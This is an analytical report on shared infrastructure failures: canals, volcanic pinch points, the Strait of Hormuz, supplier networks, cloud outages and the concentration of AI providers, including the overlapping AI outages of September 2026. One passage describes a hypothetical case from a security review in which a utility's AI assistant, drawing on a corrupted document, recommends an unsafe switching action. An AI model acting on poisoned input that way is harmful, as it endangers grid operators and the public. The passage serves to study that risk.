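The evidence that reliable power leads people to prepare less is suggestive but thin. TAB described public awareness of blackout risks in Germany as still in its infancy. Germany has one of the world's most reliable grids, but TAB could not test whether awareness would be higher if the grid were less reliable. Reliability seems to reduce private backup without eliminating it. Firms are more likely to own generators in countries where power cuts are common, but a 2009 World Bank study of African firms by Vivien Foster and Jevgenijs Steinbuks predicted that about a fifth would still own one if the supply never failed.

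Spain's restart plan is a more direct example. A full test would mean deliberately blacking out part of the country, which becomes less acceptable as people rely more on constant power. According to Digital Substation, the Iberian panel's report now advises testing black-start plants every three years, which is a way to practice without waiting for a disaster.

Other evidence counts against reliability as the main explanation. The GSMA's analysis found that the blackout affected Spain's mobile operators very differently, probably because some had much more backup power than others. They had all used the same dependable grid for decades, so their different choices must have had other causes, such as cost or company policy. Reliability explains even less in Texas, where a freeze in February 2011 had caused rolling blackouts and federal investigators had recommended protecting power stations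 and gas wells against the cold. Many owners did little because the work was expensive and largely voluntary, and much of the same equipment froze again ten years later.

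## Which systems does the whole world share, and why are they hard to see?

When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in 2025, the lines to France disconnected and almost all of the rest of Europe kept its power. No similar disconnection can protect a country from a failure of the satellites that set its clocks, the canals that carry its freight or the foreign factories that make its computer chips. A government often can't inspect foreign systems or order repairs to them, as it can with its own grid, and sometimes it doesn't know which ones its people rely on.

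In *Globally Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Kallenborn and Willis define the term as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on many countries in several regions of the world. They adapted the US government's definition of domestic critical infrastructure. Specialists had long studied canals, cables and satellites separately, but hardly anyone had treated them as a single category. When Kallenborn and Willis searched Google Scholar for "globally critical infrastructure" in 2024, they got ten results, and only one used the phrase in their sense.

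### What counts as globally critical

Kallenborn and Willis list five kinds of consequence. A failure can kill or injure people, cause economic losses, weaken governments or national security, damage ecosystems, or reduce what people are able to do and be, which covers their freedoms, dignity and basic needs. They judge the consequences by intensity, geographic extent and duration, which have to be weighed together. Losing the whole Global Positioning System (GPS) for a fraction of a second might not matter, they say, while a permanent 25% cut in the capacity of the Suez or Panama Canal could have immense economic effects. They set no thresholds, because deciding how many deaths or dollars make a system "critical" is a political choice.

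Something close to the canal example has since happened. From late 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked ships in the Red Sea, driving much of the traffic away from the Suez Canal. About 13,200 ships used the canal in 2024, half as many as the year before. Freight prices rose steeply and Egypt lost more than half its canal revenue, yet world trade in goods grew by almost 3% that year. The disruption was widespread and prolonged, but it was debilitating for few countries because ships could sail round Africa instead.

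A system can be global in this sense for any of three reasons:

- It works only as a worldwide system. Every country has banks, but payments between them rely on SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages across borders.
- It provides a service that nothing else could easily replace, like the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which stores spare seeds of the world's food crops.
- It carries an unusually large share of something, or connects parts that would otherwise be far apart. The Suez Canal is one example. Another is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which made 92% of the most advanced chips according to a 2021 estimate that Kallenborn and Willis cite.

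Some of their examples stretch the definition. One is ITER, a fusion experiment still under construction in France. Its loss would set back research, but no country would miss its services next week or next year. The seed vault is a better candidate, though its loss would do serious harm only if another disaster destroyed crops or seed collections elsewhere. Both would fail the last of the four tests for an exposed society, because people can do without them for a long time.

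Satellite navigation passes that test more easily, and few of its users know how much they depend on it. GPS satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. A phone works out its position by comparing the arrival times of several signals, but many receivers stay fixed in buildings because their owners want only the time. Financial markets use the time signal to order transactions, grid operators use it to locate faults, and phone companies use it to synchronise their masts. The UK government (2026) lists communications, navigation, finance, energy and emergency response among the essential services that rely on space.

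Kallenborn and Willis, citing a 2022 House of Commons committee report, say 17% of Britain's annual GDP depends on satellite services and a five-day disruption could cost up to £3.2 billion. Wired-Gov's *Government needs to take action if UK is to be a winner*, a summary of a later parliamentary report, puts the share at 18%.

An outage would cost less than the 17% figure suggests. British GDP was about £2.5 trillion in 2022, so the 17% that depends on satellites produced roughly £5.8 billion in five days. A loss of £3.2 billion would be a little over half of that, or 0.13% of the year's GDP. A supermarket whose lorries use satellite navigation can count towards the 17%, but its drivers could still find their way using road signs. The cost is also uncertain. In 2017 the consultancy London Economics estimated that losing navigation satellites alone for five days would cost Britain £5.2 billion,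 more than the £3.2 billion for satellite services in general.

### Other people's canals

A government can require its own water companies to keep spare pumps, but the interior ministry and regulators that normally protect infrastructure have no jurisdiction over a foreign canal authority. Kallenborn and Willis point out that protecting the canal then falls to diplomats, trade officials and sometimes soldiers, who can persuade, pay or threaten the authority but cannot inspect it.

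In September 2019 a drone and missile attack attributed to Iran hit oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia. It halved Saudi oil production and removed about 5% of the world's supply. China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, the biggest buyers of Saudi oil, had no say over how the Saudis defended the plants. But both the buyers and Saudi Arabia had oil in storage, and prices fell back within a few weeks.

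Shared systems are also hard for outsiders to assess because the host country may keep their weak points secret for security or commercial reasons, and it may judge the risks differently. The Suez Canal is a route to Asia for European importers, but for Egypt it is also national territory and a large source of income. Kallenborn and Willis cite research concluding that the canal's economic benefits depend most on the stability of the Egyptian regime. A foreign government assessing the risk therefore has to study Egyptian politics and public finances as well as dredging.

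Some countries haven't published a list of critical infrastructure even for their own territory. A review of 194 countries, which Kallenborn and Willis cite, found published lists for 96% of countries in Europe and North America but only 28% in Africa. The United States once compiled a secret list of foreign sites it depended on, which WikiLeaks published. An economist who studied the list found that it differed significantly from what the country counted as critical at home. The government no longer maintains the list, but officials have begun work on a replacement.

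Hosting a shared system gives a country some power over others. In 2023, Kazakhstan seized Russian property at the Baikonur spaceport in a dispute over $26 million of unpaid debts. But hosting one can also attract attack. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956 after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Shared dependence restrains some attackers, since a state that blocked the Panama Canal would hold up its own ships too. Shared dependence gives no protection against a drought or a steering error, and little against an extremist group that wants to cause as much disorder as it can.

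### Small hazards in busy places

In March 2021, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in strong winds and blocked the Suez Canal for six days. Kallenborn and Willis cite an estimate that this held up $9.6 billion of trade a day. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, put the cost at $6 billion to $10 billion a week. The daily figure is the value of the waiting cargo, nearly all of which arrived late, while the weekly figure is an estimate of the loss to trade.

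A blocked route also ties up ships. Suppose a company sends a ship from Asia to Europe every week, and the round trip through Suez takes twelve weeks, so the company needs twelve ships. If the round trip around Africa takes fourteen weeks, it needs fourteen ships to carry the same cargo. When every company on the route needs a sixth more ships at once, ships become scarce even on routes that don't use the canal.

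Mani and colleagues make a similar argument about volcanoes. Volcanologists grade eruptions on an explosivity index from 0 to 8, and each step from 2 upwards means roughly ten times as much erupted material. Research on global catastrophe had concentrated on eruptions of grade 7 or 8, which can cool the whole planet. Mani and colleagues argue that grades 3 to 6 also deserve attention, because ports, flight paths, cables and factories have clustered near volcanoes that could produce them. They identify seven of these clusters, which they call "pinch points".

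| Pinch point | Possible source | What is nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Taiwan | Tatun volcanoes | Port of Taipei, supplies for chip factories |
| China–North Korea border | Mount Paektu | Busy air routes from Seoul to Japan, shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Taal and others | At least 17 submarine cables, a main shipping route |
| Strait of Malacca | Volcanoes on Sumatra and Java | Shipping between Asia and the west, flights through Singapore |
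| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Approaches to Suez, cables, European airspace |
| North Atlantic | Icelandic volcanoes | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker, Glacier Peak | Seattle's airports and seaports |

Their main evidence is a comparison of two eruptions. In 2010 Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, a grade 4 eruption, sent ash over Europe. Authorities closed the airspace, which cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was a hundred times larger but caused about $740 million in economic damage, in 2021 prices. The smaller eruption cost nearly seven times as much because it disrupted some of the world's busiest air routes.

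This supports the claim that location can matter more than size, but $5 billion was less than 0.01% of world output in 2010, far short of a global catastrophe. The comparison of costs also leaves out the hundreds of people Pinatubo killed. Much of the disruption in 2010 came from a rule that aircraft must avoid any ash at all, which regulators replaced with limits on ash concentration during the eruption. A year later another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted more powerfully, but airlines cancelled only about 900 flights, compared with around 100,000 in 2010. The new rule helped, as did the winds and the type of ash.

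Mani and colleagues also quote estimates that the world could lose up to $2.51 trillion of output over five years if an eruption of Mount Merapi in Java closed the airspace over Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, and up to $7.63 trillion if Mount Rainier erupted. These losses are roughly 0.6% and 1.8% of world output over five years. Both estimates come from models of grade 6 eruptions, the size of Pinatubo. Grades 3 to 6 cover about a thousandfold range in erupted material, so we can infer little from these estimates about the moderate eruptions lower in the range. Mani and colleagues don't estimate how likely an eruption is at any of the seven places.

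The best evidence that an ordinary hazard can do widespread damage at a pinch point is the December 2006 earthquake off Taiwan. It was magnitude 7.0, and earthquakes at least that strong happen about fifteen times a year worldwide. It set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait, which reduced Hong Kong's communications capacity by up to 80% and disrupted financial markets across the region. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables.

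Tonga suffered a much more violent event, but it did less damage abroad. In January 2022 an undersea volcano destroyed 80 kilometres of the country's only international cable, according to *When digital systems fail* (2026), a report by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), UNDRR and the Paris university Sciences Po. The nearest repair ship was more than 4,200 kilometres away, and Tonga waited five weeks for repairs. Few people elsewhere noticed, because almost no foreign traffic went through Tonga. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* warns that the after-effects of an eruption can damage repaired infrastructure again months or years later.

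### The Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 a war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The case can help identify which goods share the route, who has another way to get them, and whether stocks would outlast a closure. It can't support the claim that small hazards now do as much damage as large ones, because a war is not a modest shock.

For oil, the dependence was well known before the war. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that about 20 million barrels a day went through the strait in 2024, a fifth of world consumption. Pipelines across Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had spare capacity for about 2.6 million barrels a day, so a complete closure would leave about 17 million with no export route. Before the war, governments in the International Energy Agency held about 1.2 billion barrels of emergency stocks. That would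 be enough to replace the missing oil for roughly ten weeks, but governments couldn't pump it out of storage that quickly, so shortages would begin earlier.

Natural gas supplies are less protected than oil supplies. About a fifth of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas went through the Strait of Hormuz, most of it from Qatar, which has no pipeline that could take its gas to the open ocean. Importing countries store gas, but they have no shared emergency reserve on the scale of the one for oil.

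Other dependencies are less obvious. Qatar also produces roughly a third of the world's helium, which it separates from its natural gas. Hospitals need helium to cool the magnets in MRI scanners, and chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers. Gulf countries also turn gas into urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. If a closure makes farmers miss the time for spreading fertiliser, the effect appears in the next harvest, perhaps after tankers are moving again. A hospital manager or a farmer could follow the oil price closely without realising that their supplies came through the same strait.

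Wartime prices are a poor measure of what the strait alone is worth. Traders also pay more because they fear damage to oilfields and ports, and insurers charge more to cover ships. Releases from emergency stocks lower prices and hide part of the shortage. To separate the effect of the route from the war's other effects, researchers would have to compare goods that were shipped through the strait but differed in their stocks or alternative routes.

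### Suppliers of suppliers

Shared suppliers can be harder to see than tanker routes. Carmakers learned that their paint suppliers depended on the same pigment factory only when Japan's 2011 tsunami shut it down. The factory, owned by the German company Merck, was the only one in the world making Xirallic, a pigment that gives car paint a sparkle.

The pigment shortage did little harm. Ford told dealers to stop ordering one shade of black and limited some reds, but cars in other colours went on selling. Merck restarted the factory within about two months and later began making the pigment in Germany as well. The same disaster stopped a factory belonging to Renesas, which supplied about 40% of the world's microcontrollers for cars. Both suppliers were hard to replace, but the chip shortage held up production in several countries because cars cannot run without the chips that control their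 engines and brakes.

Carmakers did not know about the shared pigment because a buyer normally deals only with its direct suppliers. Those suppliers may refuse to name their own, since a customer could use the names to bargain over prices or to buy direct. The number of suppliers also grows quickly with each level. If a company has 200 suppliers, and every supplier has 50 of its own, there could be 10,000 at the second level and 500,000 at the third, or fewer if some suppliers are shared. The company needs to find these shared suppliers, but it can't do so by asking each supplier whether it is reliable.

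For a firm with 40 direct suppliers, the 12% to 13% overlap in the research that Manheim cites would mean that about five of them share a supplier. Whether this matters depends on what the five sell. If two of them sell the same bolt, and the firm buys from both in case one fails, the second is almost useless as a backup when the steel mill they share shuts down. If the five sell unrelated parts, the firm never had a backup for any of them, but it would run out of all five together. The percentage doesn't distinguish these cases. It may also not apply to the whole economy, since the study has "the high-tech sector" in its title.

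To see the shared suppliers, someone needs records of who sells to whom across a whole economy. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, had them for Hungary, where firms report their sales to one another for value added tax. From the 2017 records they reconstructed a network of 91,595 firms. They then calculated what would happen if each one failed:

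1. Remove one firm from the network.
2. Reduce the output of its customers, which have lost an input. If the input is essential, output falls in proportion. A furniture maker with half its timber makes half as many tables, but one with half its usual accounting help can carry on for a while.
3. Allow for substitutes. If the failed firm had a small share of its market, its customers can replace most of what it sold. If it had a large share, they can't.
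4. Reduce the sales of its suppliers, which have lost a customer.
5. Pass these losses on to the next firms up and down the chain, and continue until output stops falling.
6. Add up the lost production as a share of the national total, then put everything back and repeat the calculation for the next firm.

For most Hungarian firms, failure would affect close to 0% of national production. But for 32 firms, 0.035% of the total, the failure of any one would affect about 23%. These firms depend on one another so closely that the failure of any one would bring down much the same part of the economy. The 23% is therefore not a measure of their combined output, and the effects of two failures can't be added together to get 46%.

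Size did not explain which firms were dangerous, because some of them were fairly small but sold something essential to firms that many others relied on. A finance ministry that watched only the largest employers would have missed these smaller firms.

The 23% comes from a model, and some of its assumptions push the figure up. Diem and colleagues had to infer from each firm's industry which inputs were essential. They also assumed that firms hold no stocks, redesign no products and find no unusual substitutes. Real firms do all of these things, given time. In 2011, for example, the carmakers sold cars in other colours. The model is more convincing for ranking firms by how much depends on them than for forecasting what one bankruptcy would do.

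Diem and colleagues could do this work because a tax authority had collected the data and one of them worked at Hungary's central bank. Firms have no access to such data. The records also cover only sales within Hungary, so they would not show that two Hungarian firms bought the same chemical from one factory in Japan. A national tax office can't see the whole of an international supply chain, and there is no world tax office to combine the records of different countries.

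### The Amazon cloud failure of October 2025

Cloud computing companies rent out computers and software over the internet. Their customers often build services on top of one another's, so an app may depend on a data centre that neither its users nor its makers have heard of. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest of these companies, and according to InfoQ (2025) its most popular region is Northern Virginia, where the failure began late on 19 October.

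The failure started with DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other products use. Programs find it by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what happened next (times are Pacific):

1. One program draws up plans for the directory entries, and three others, running separately so that each can cover for the rest, put the plans into effect. One of the three was running unusually slowly and applied an old plan over a newer one. At almost the same moment, another was deleting old plans. The deletion left DynamoDB's entry for the region blank, and the automatic system could not repair it.
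2. From 11:48 pm, programs in the region that looked up DynamoDB got no address. Staff restored the entry by hand, and connections were back by 2:40 am.
3. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, had been using DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. When the database returned, EC2's control system tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once. There were so many that requests expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue. Customers couldn't start new virtual computers until staff slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.
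4. New virtual computers then began to start faster than their network settings could reach them. Load balancers, which share out traffic among machines, tested these computers, got no proper answer and took them out of use. From 5:30 am this caused connection errors, including for machines that were working. Staff eventually switched off the automatic removal.
5. Amazon dates the end of the disruption to 2:20 pm on 20 October.

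The original fault lasted just under three hours, about a fifth of the total disruption. Other systems spent the rest of the time recovering from the loss of the database. The fault came from a safeguard, when two of the three duplicate programs interfered with each other. Perrow thought extra safety devices could create this kind of interaction.

The effects spread far beyond Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. In Britain, customers of several banks had trouble reaching their accounts and the tax authority's website had problems, although Amazon also has data centres in London. One reason is that companies all over the world rent computers in Virginia, often because it was Amazon's first region and tends to get new features early. Amazon also runs some functions for all its regions from Virginia, including changes to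 access permissions, so a company that kept its data in another country could still lose part of its service.

This failure was in some ways milder than the CrowdStrike crash, because technicians didn't have to visit customers' machines. Most services were back the same day, and computers in other regions kept running. Companies with a working copy of their service in a second region could switch to it, as long as the switch didn't depend on anything in Virginia. But a second copy can nearly double the bill, and testing for every hidden connection to the first is hard. InfoQ reports that the failure started a debate among engineers about redundancy, using several regions, and leaving the public cloud.

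### Where the "90 percent" comes from

According to *The perfect storm is coming*, an article from the OPEC Fund, a development finance institution, around 90% of the digital disruptions caused by natural disasters come from secondary effects rather than direct physical damage. If so, protecting data centres and cables against floods would address only a small part of the problem.

The article takes its number from the ITU report, which gives the figure as "up to 89%" and attributes it to studies of observed outages. The report's footnotes point to *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2024). The executive summary cites this paper twice in a row, once under a different lead author and with an incomplete web identifier, so a reader could mistake it for two studies.

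Mühlhofer and colleagues simulated how 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries would disrupt health care, mobility, communications and power. Their model estimates which roads, power lines, phone masts and hospitals each event would damage, traces how failures spread to dependent systems, and works out how many people would lose a service. These cascading failures accounted for 64% to 89% of the simulated disruptions.

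| Source | Share due to secondary effects | What it applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mühlhofer and colleagues | 64–89% | Four basic services, after floods and cyclones | Simulation |
| ITU | Up to 89% | Digital services, after natural hazards | "Observed outages" |
| OPEC Fund | Around 90% | Digital services, after natural disasters | ITU report |

The first retelling left out the lower end of the range, and the second left out the words "up to". A finding about two kinds of hazard also became a claim about all hazards, which would include earthquakes and the solar storms that the ITU report discusses at length.

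Even the original range depends on what the model assumes about backups. Suppose a flood destroys ten phone masts and a substation that powers another 40. If all 40 stop at once, 50 masts are down, and the cascade accounts for 80% of them. If 30 of the 40 have generators that outlast the power cut, only 20 masts are down, and the cascade accounts for 50%, even though the physical damage is the same. Mühlhofer and colleagues work largely from public data and general rules about which systems depend on which, because nobody has a complete record of the generators and spare connections in 30 countries.

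Their broader finding, that people can lose services outside the area a flood or storm hits, is more robust than any single percentage. This happened in nearly three-quarters of the simulated events. In an earlier summary of the work, *Flood and Wind-Induced Basic Service Disruptions across the Globe*, Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2023) also noted that the places that lose services may not be those where the hazard is most intense, so a planner who looked only at a flood map could miss them.

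The share of disruption that comes from direct damage also varies greatly between events. Tonga lost its internet connection because the eruption destroyed the cable. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, phone and internet equipment was mostly undamaged, and nearly all of the disruption came from the loss of power. Sturdier cables would have helped Tonga, while the Iberian networks needed bigger batteries and more fuel.

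## Does AI create new shared points of failure?

An AI service depends on cables, electricity and several companies that its users may never have heard of. Cursor, a program that helps people write software, is a convenient example because one of its suppliers failed in September 2026 and the failure was publicly documented.

### Five layers under a coding tool

When a programmer asks the application Cursor to fix a bug, Cursor sends the request to a model provider, often Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic runs the model largely on computers rented from cloud companies, and those computers depend on specialised chips and electricity. If any of these layers fails, the programmer sees only an error message.

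The application layer is the least concentrated. Cursor has many competitors, and its users can choose models from several providers. The model layer has fewer competitors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers, in which Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together. Anthropic's share of spending on coding was 54%. Menlo Ventures, the investment firm that ran the survey, owns part of Anthropic, so the ranking is more suspect than the finding that spending is concentrated in three companies.

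Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world cloud computing market in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Anthropic spreads its purchases across providers. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists a commitment to spend over $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, as well as about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

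Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power and also competes with it, because SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, makes a rival model called Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026). That is far more warning than a power cut gives, but still little time to replace a data centre of this size. Musk has said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power becomes very scarce, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

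Anthropic uses chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a design fault in one kind shouldn't stop the other two. But TSMC manufactures the main AI chips for all three companies. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC took about 71% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A buyer who uses all three kinds of chip therefore still depends on one manufacturer, as the carmakers depended on the pigment factory. The fast memory that sits beside these chips comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

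How quickly a failure hurts matters as much as how concentrated the layer is:

| Layer | Concentration | If the largest supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Many competitors | Its own users notice at once |
| Model provider | Three firms with nearly 90% of US business spending | Applications fail within seconds unless they can switch |
| Cloud | Three firms with just over 60% of the market | Models fail within seconds unless they run elsewhere too |
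| Chip manufacture | One firm with about 71% of contract revenue | Existing chips keep running, but growth and repairs slow over months |
| Electricity | Many suppliers, but data centres cluster in a few regions | Batteries last minutes, then diesel generators take over |

TSMC is the hardest of these companies to replace, but today's AI services would keep running without it. A bad network setting at a cloud company can stop them within hours.

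### How much infrastructure runs on AI?

Companies use AI far more for office work than for running pumps and power lines. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, and the most common uses involved analysing or producing text. Infrastructure companies also use AI for office work. California's grid operator began a trial in 2025 of software that reads reports about equipment outages, and staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station use a language model to search technical documents. If either tool fails, staff have to read more themselves, but the failure doesn't switch any equipment on or off. The Diablo Canyon tool also runs on computers at the site, so a cloud failure wouldn't affect it.

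Grid operators have used older kinds of machine learning for years, for instance to forecast demand and wind. These programs often run on the operator's own servers, and an operator who loses today's forecast can start from yesterday's. But in December 2025, security agencies in the United States, Australia and several allied countries advised that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial control systems.

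That advice isn't evidence of what staff actually do. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effects on the security of critical infrastructure, warns about "shadow AI", tools that employees use without approval or records. An engineer who pastes an alarm message into a public chatbot adds a dependency that will not appear on any map of the utility's systems. Nobody seems to have counted how many control rooms would lose something they need if the main AI services stopped.

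Thapa and colleagues argue that AI changes how failures spread as well as where they start. In their main example, an electricity company's AI assistant draws on a corrupted document and recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which strains neighbouring systems and slows the repair. A map of cables and substations would not show this route, because the connection is a shared document or model. The example is hypothetical and the review is a qualitative synthesis, so they show how such a failure could happen but give little evidence of how often it will.

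### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026 in America, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had service problems. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California, and come mainly from the companies' status pages, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies Anthropic's log.

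| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on its website, in its apps and on the social network X |
| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has found the cause of its errors |
| 14:17 | Cursor reports errors from Anthropic's models |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 14:45 to 15:15 | Users report trouble with Google's Gemini |
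| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, but more errors follow |
| 15:25 | Only two Claude models are still affected |
| 16:16 | Anthropic's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| About 17:07 | Grok is back |

The accounts disagree slightly about OpenAI. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that the company opened its incident at 14:58, fifteen minutes after the routing error began. The gap is probably the delay between the fault and the first public notice of it. All three services had problems at the same time for at most 93 minutes, and many requests to Claude and ChatGPT still worked during that period.

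SpaceXAI said that an outage at its Memphis compute centre had affected Grok, and it apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Musk promised corrective action, but the company didn't disclose what caused the outage, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

The apology doesn't identify the partners. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since it rents capacity in Memphis and its errors began within minutes of Grok's. But TechYes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (2026) reports that Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an external cause when WIRED asked. According to IsDown's AI-generated summary, users got a message meaning "overloaded". That would be expected if Anthropic had suddenly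 lost some of its computers, but a surge of requests or a fault in its own software could produce the same message.

Whether Gemini also had an outage is doubtful. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* cites a sharp rise in complaints and failed calls to Gemini from outside services. Google's public history shows no incident that day. Complaints alone would be weak evidence, because people whose chatbot has stopped working tend to report every chatbot, but that wouldn't explain the failed calls. The half-hour of reported Gemini trouble almost exactly matches the time of OpenAI's routing error. Perhaps people who couldn't reach ChatGPT tried Gemini and briefly overloaded it, but this is a guess.

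ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a similar guess about OpenAI. Some users on X suspected a domino effect, in which people locked out of Grok and Claude moved to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error, which doesn't require a surge in traffic and which began 80 minutes after Claude's error. Extra traffic can expose a hidden routing fault, so the two explanations are compatible, but the companies have published nothing to support the combination.

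### Could it have been a coincidence?

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted on the day of the outage that outages are common but all three services rarely fail at once. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, ChatGPT was working 99.64% of the time over 90 days and Claude's website 99.4%, which works out to roughly 8 and 13 hours of downtime.

Suppose that each of the three services fails 16 times a year for three hours at a time, which is close to those figures. If the failures are independent and equally likely at any hour, all three will overlap about once in 690 years. But failures are not equally likely at any hour, because traffic peaks in American working hours, which is also when engineers make changes. If every failure falls within the 2,080 working hours in a year, all three will overlap about once in 39 years.

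The pairs are more informative. On the same assumptions, the chance that an unrelated Claude failure begins within seven minutes of a given Grok failure, before or after, is about 1 in 560. The chance that an unrelated OpenAI failure overlaps with a three-hour outage is about 1 in 22. So Claude's and Grok's failures were fairly likely to be connected, probably through Memphis, while OpenAI's could easily have been a coincidence. The calculation can't identify the connection, though, and times on status pages are approximate. People also do this kind of calculation only after a striking coincidence, which makes any coincidence look more suspicious than it should.

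According to CircleID, the news site Ars Technica checked the status pages of Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and the network company Cloudflare, and found no major incidents reported at the time. The early reports confirmed no common cause. Unless the companies publish more about what happened in Memphis, the event is best described as three overlapping outages, two of which may have shared a supplier.

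### A supplier failure with a known cause

An outage six weeks earlier is better evidence that AI companies depend on suppliers they don't control. According to OpenAI (2026), a company that provides its infrastructure was doing routine network maintenance on 23 July. The company's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to additional devices, including some that carried traffic in and out of whole regions, and removed the routes that directed traffic. ChatGPT, Codex and the service that other companies build on all began to fail at 7:44 am California time.

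OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic away from the affected region about an hour later, and the supplier had reversed the change by about 11:26. Then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a network with requests, switched on across more regions and dropped traffic that OpenAI's services needed. Engineers had to get the defences lifted, and full recovery took until 2:26 pm. A safeguard also prolonged Amazon's cloud failure in October 2025.

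OpenAI plans to spread important services over more regions and rehearse the loss of one. This would help with a regional fault, but it wouldn't protect against every fault inside the company. In another incident, OpenAI traced failures in ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers to a single configuration update, which stopped an internal service from retrieving users' data. The products have different customers, but they all needed that service to log people in.

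### What stopped on 3 September

Cursor is the clearest case of harm to another company's customers. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) records 2 hours and 14 minutes of problems with Cursor's editor and automated agents. Users could have switched to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI was also having problems for about 80% of that time. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, likewise concludes that firms using a second AI provider as a fallback may find that it is also down.

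Most activity continued. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) observed that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. In its examples, Slovenes couldn't have ChatGPT correct their texts or Claude write their code. None of these accounts describes a hospital, a utility or a payment network that had to close.

Smaller losses could easily have gone unreported. A clinic whose note-taking software fails for two hours runs late but doesn't announce it publicly. Still, the morning was a reasonable test of the short-tolerance part of the definition of an exposed society, and most users coped by waiting or doing the work themselves. Those who did the work themselves could do so because they still knew how, and people may lose that skill over time.

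Overload could make future failures worse as more companies set up automatic switching between AI providers. Suppose four equal providers each run at 75% of capacity. If one fails and its customers spread evenly over the other three, those three are full but keep working. If two fail, each survivor faces demand equal to 150% of its capacity. Automatic switching is therefore useful for small failures but dangerous for big ones, much as in the load-sharing networks that Brummitt and colleagues modelled. Surviving providers can avoid the overload by refusing some of the extra work.

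### Different models, the same mistakes

Services can also fail together while everything is running normally, if their models all give the same wrong answer. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021, using hiring as an example. Suppose ten employers each screen applicants in their own way, and each wrongly rejects a good candidate 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same software with the same error rate, the chance is 20%. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that a shared algorithm can leave employers with worse hires overall, even when it is more accurate than any of the methods it replaced.

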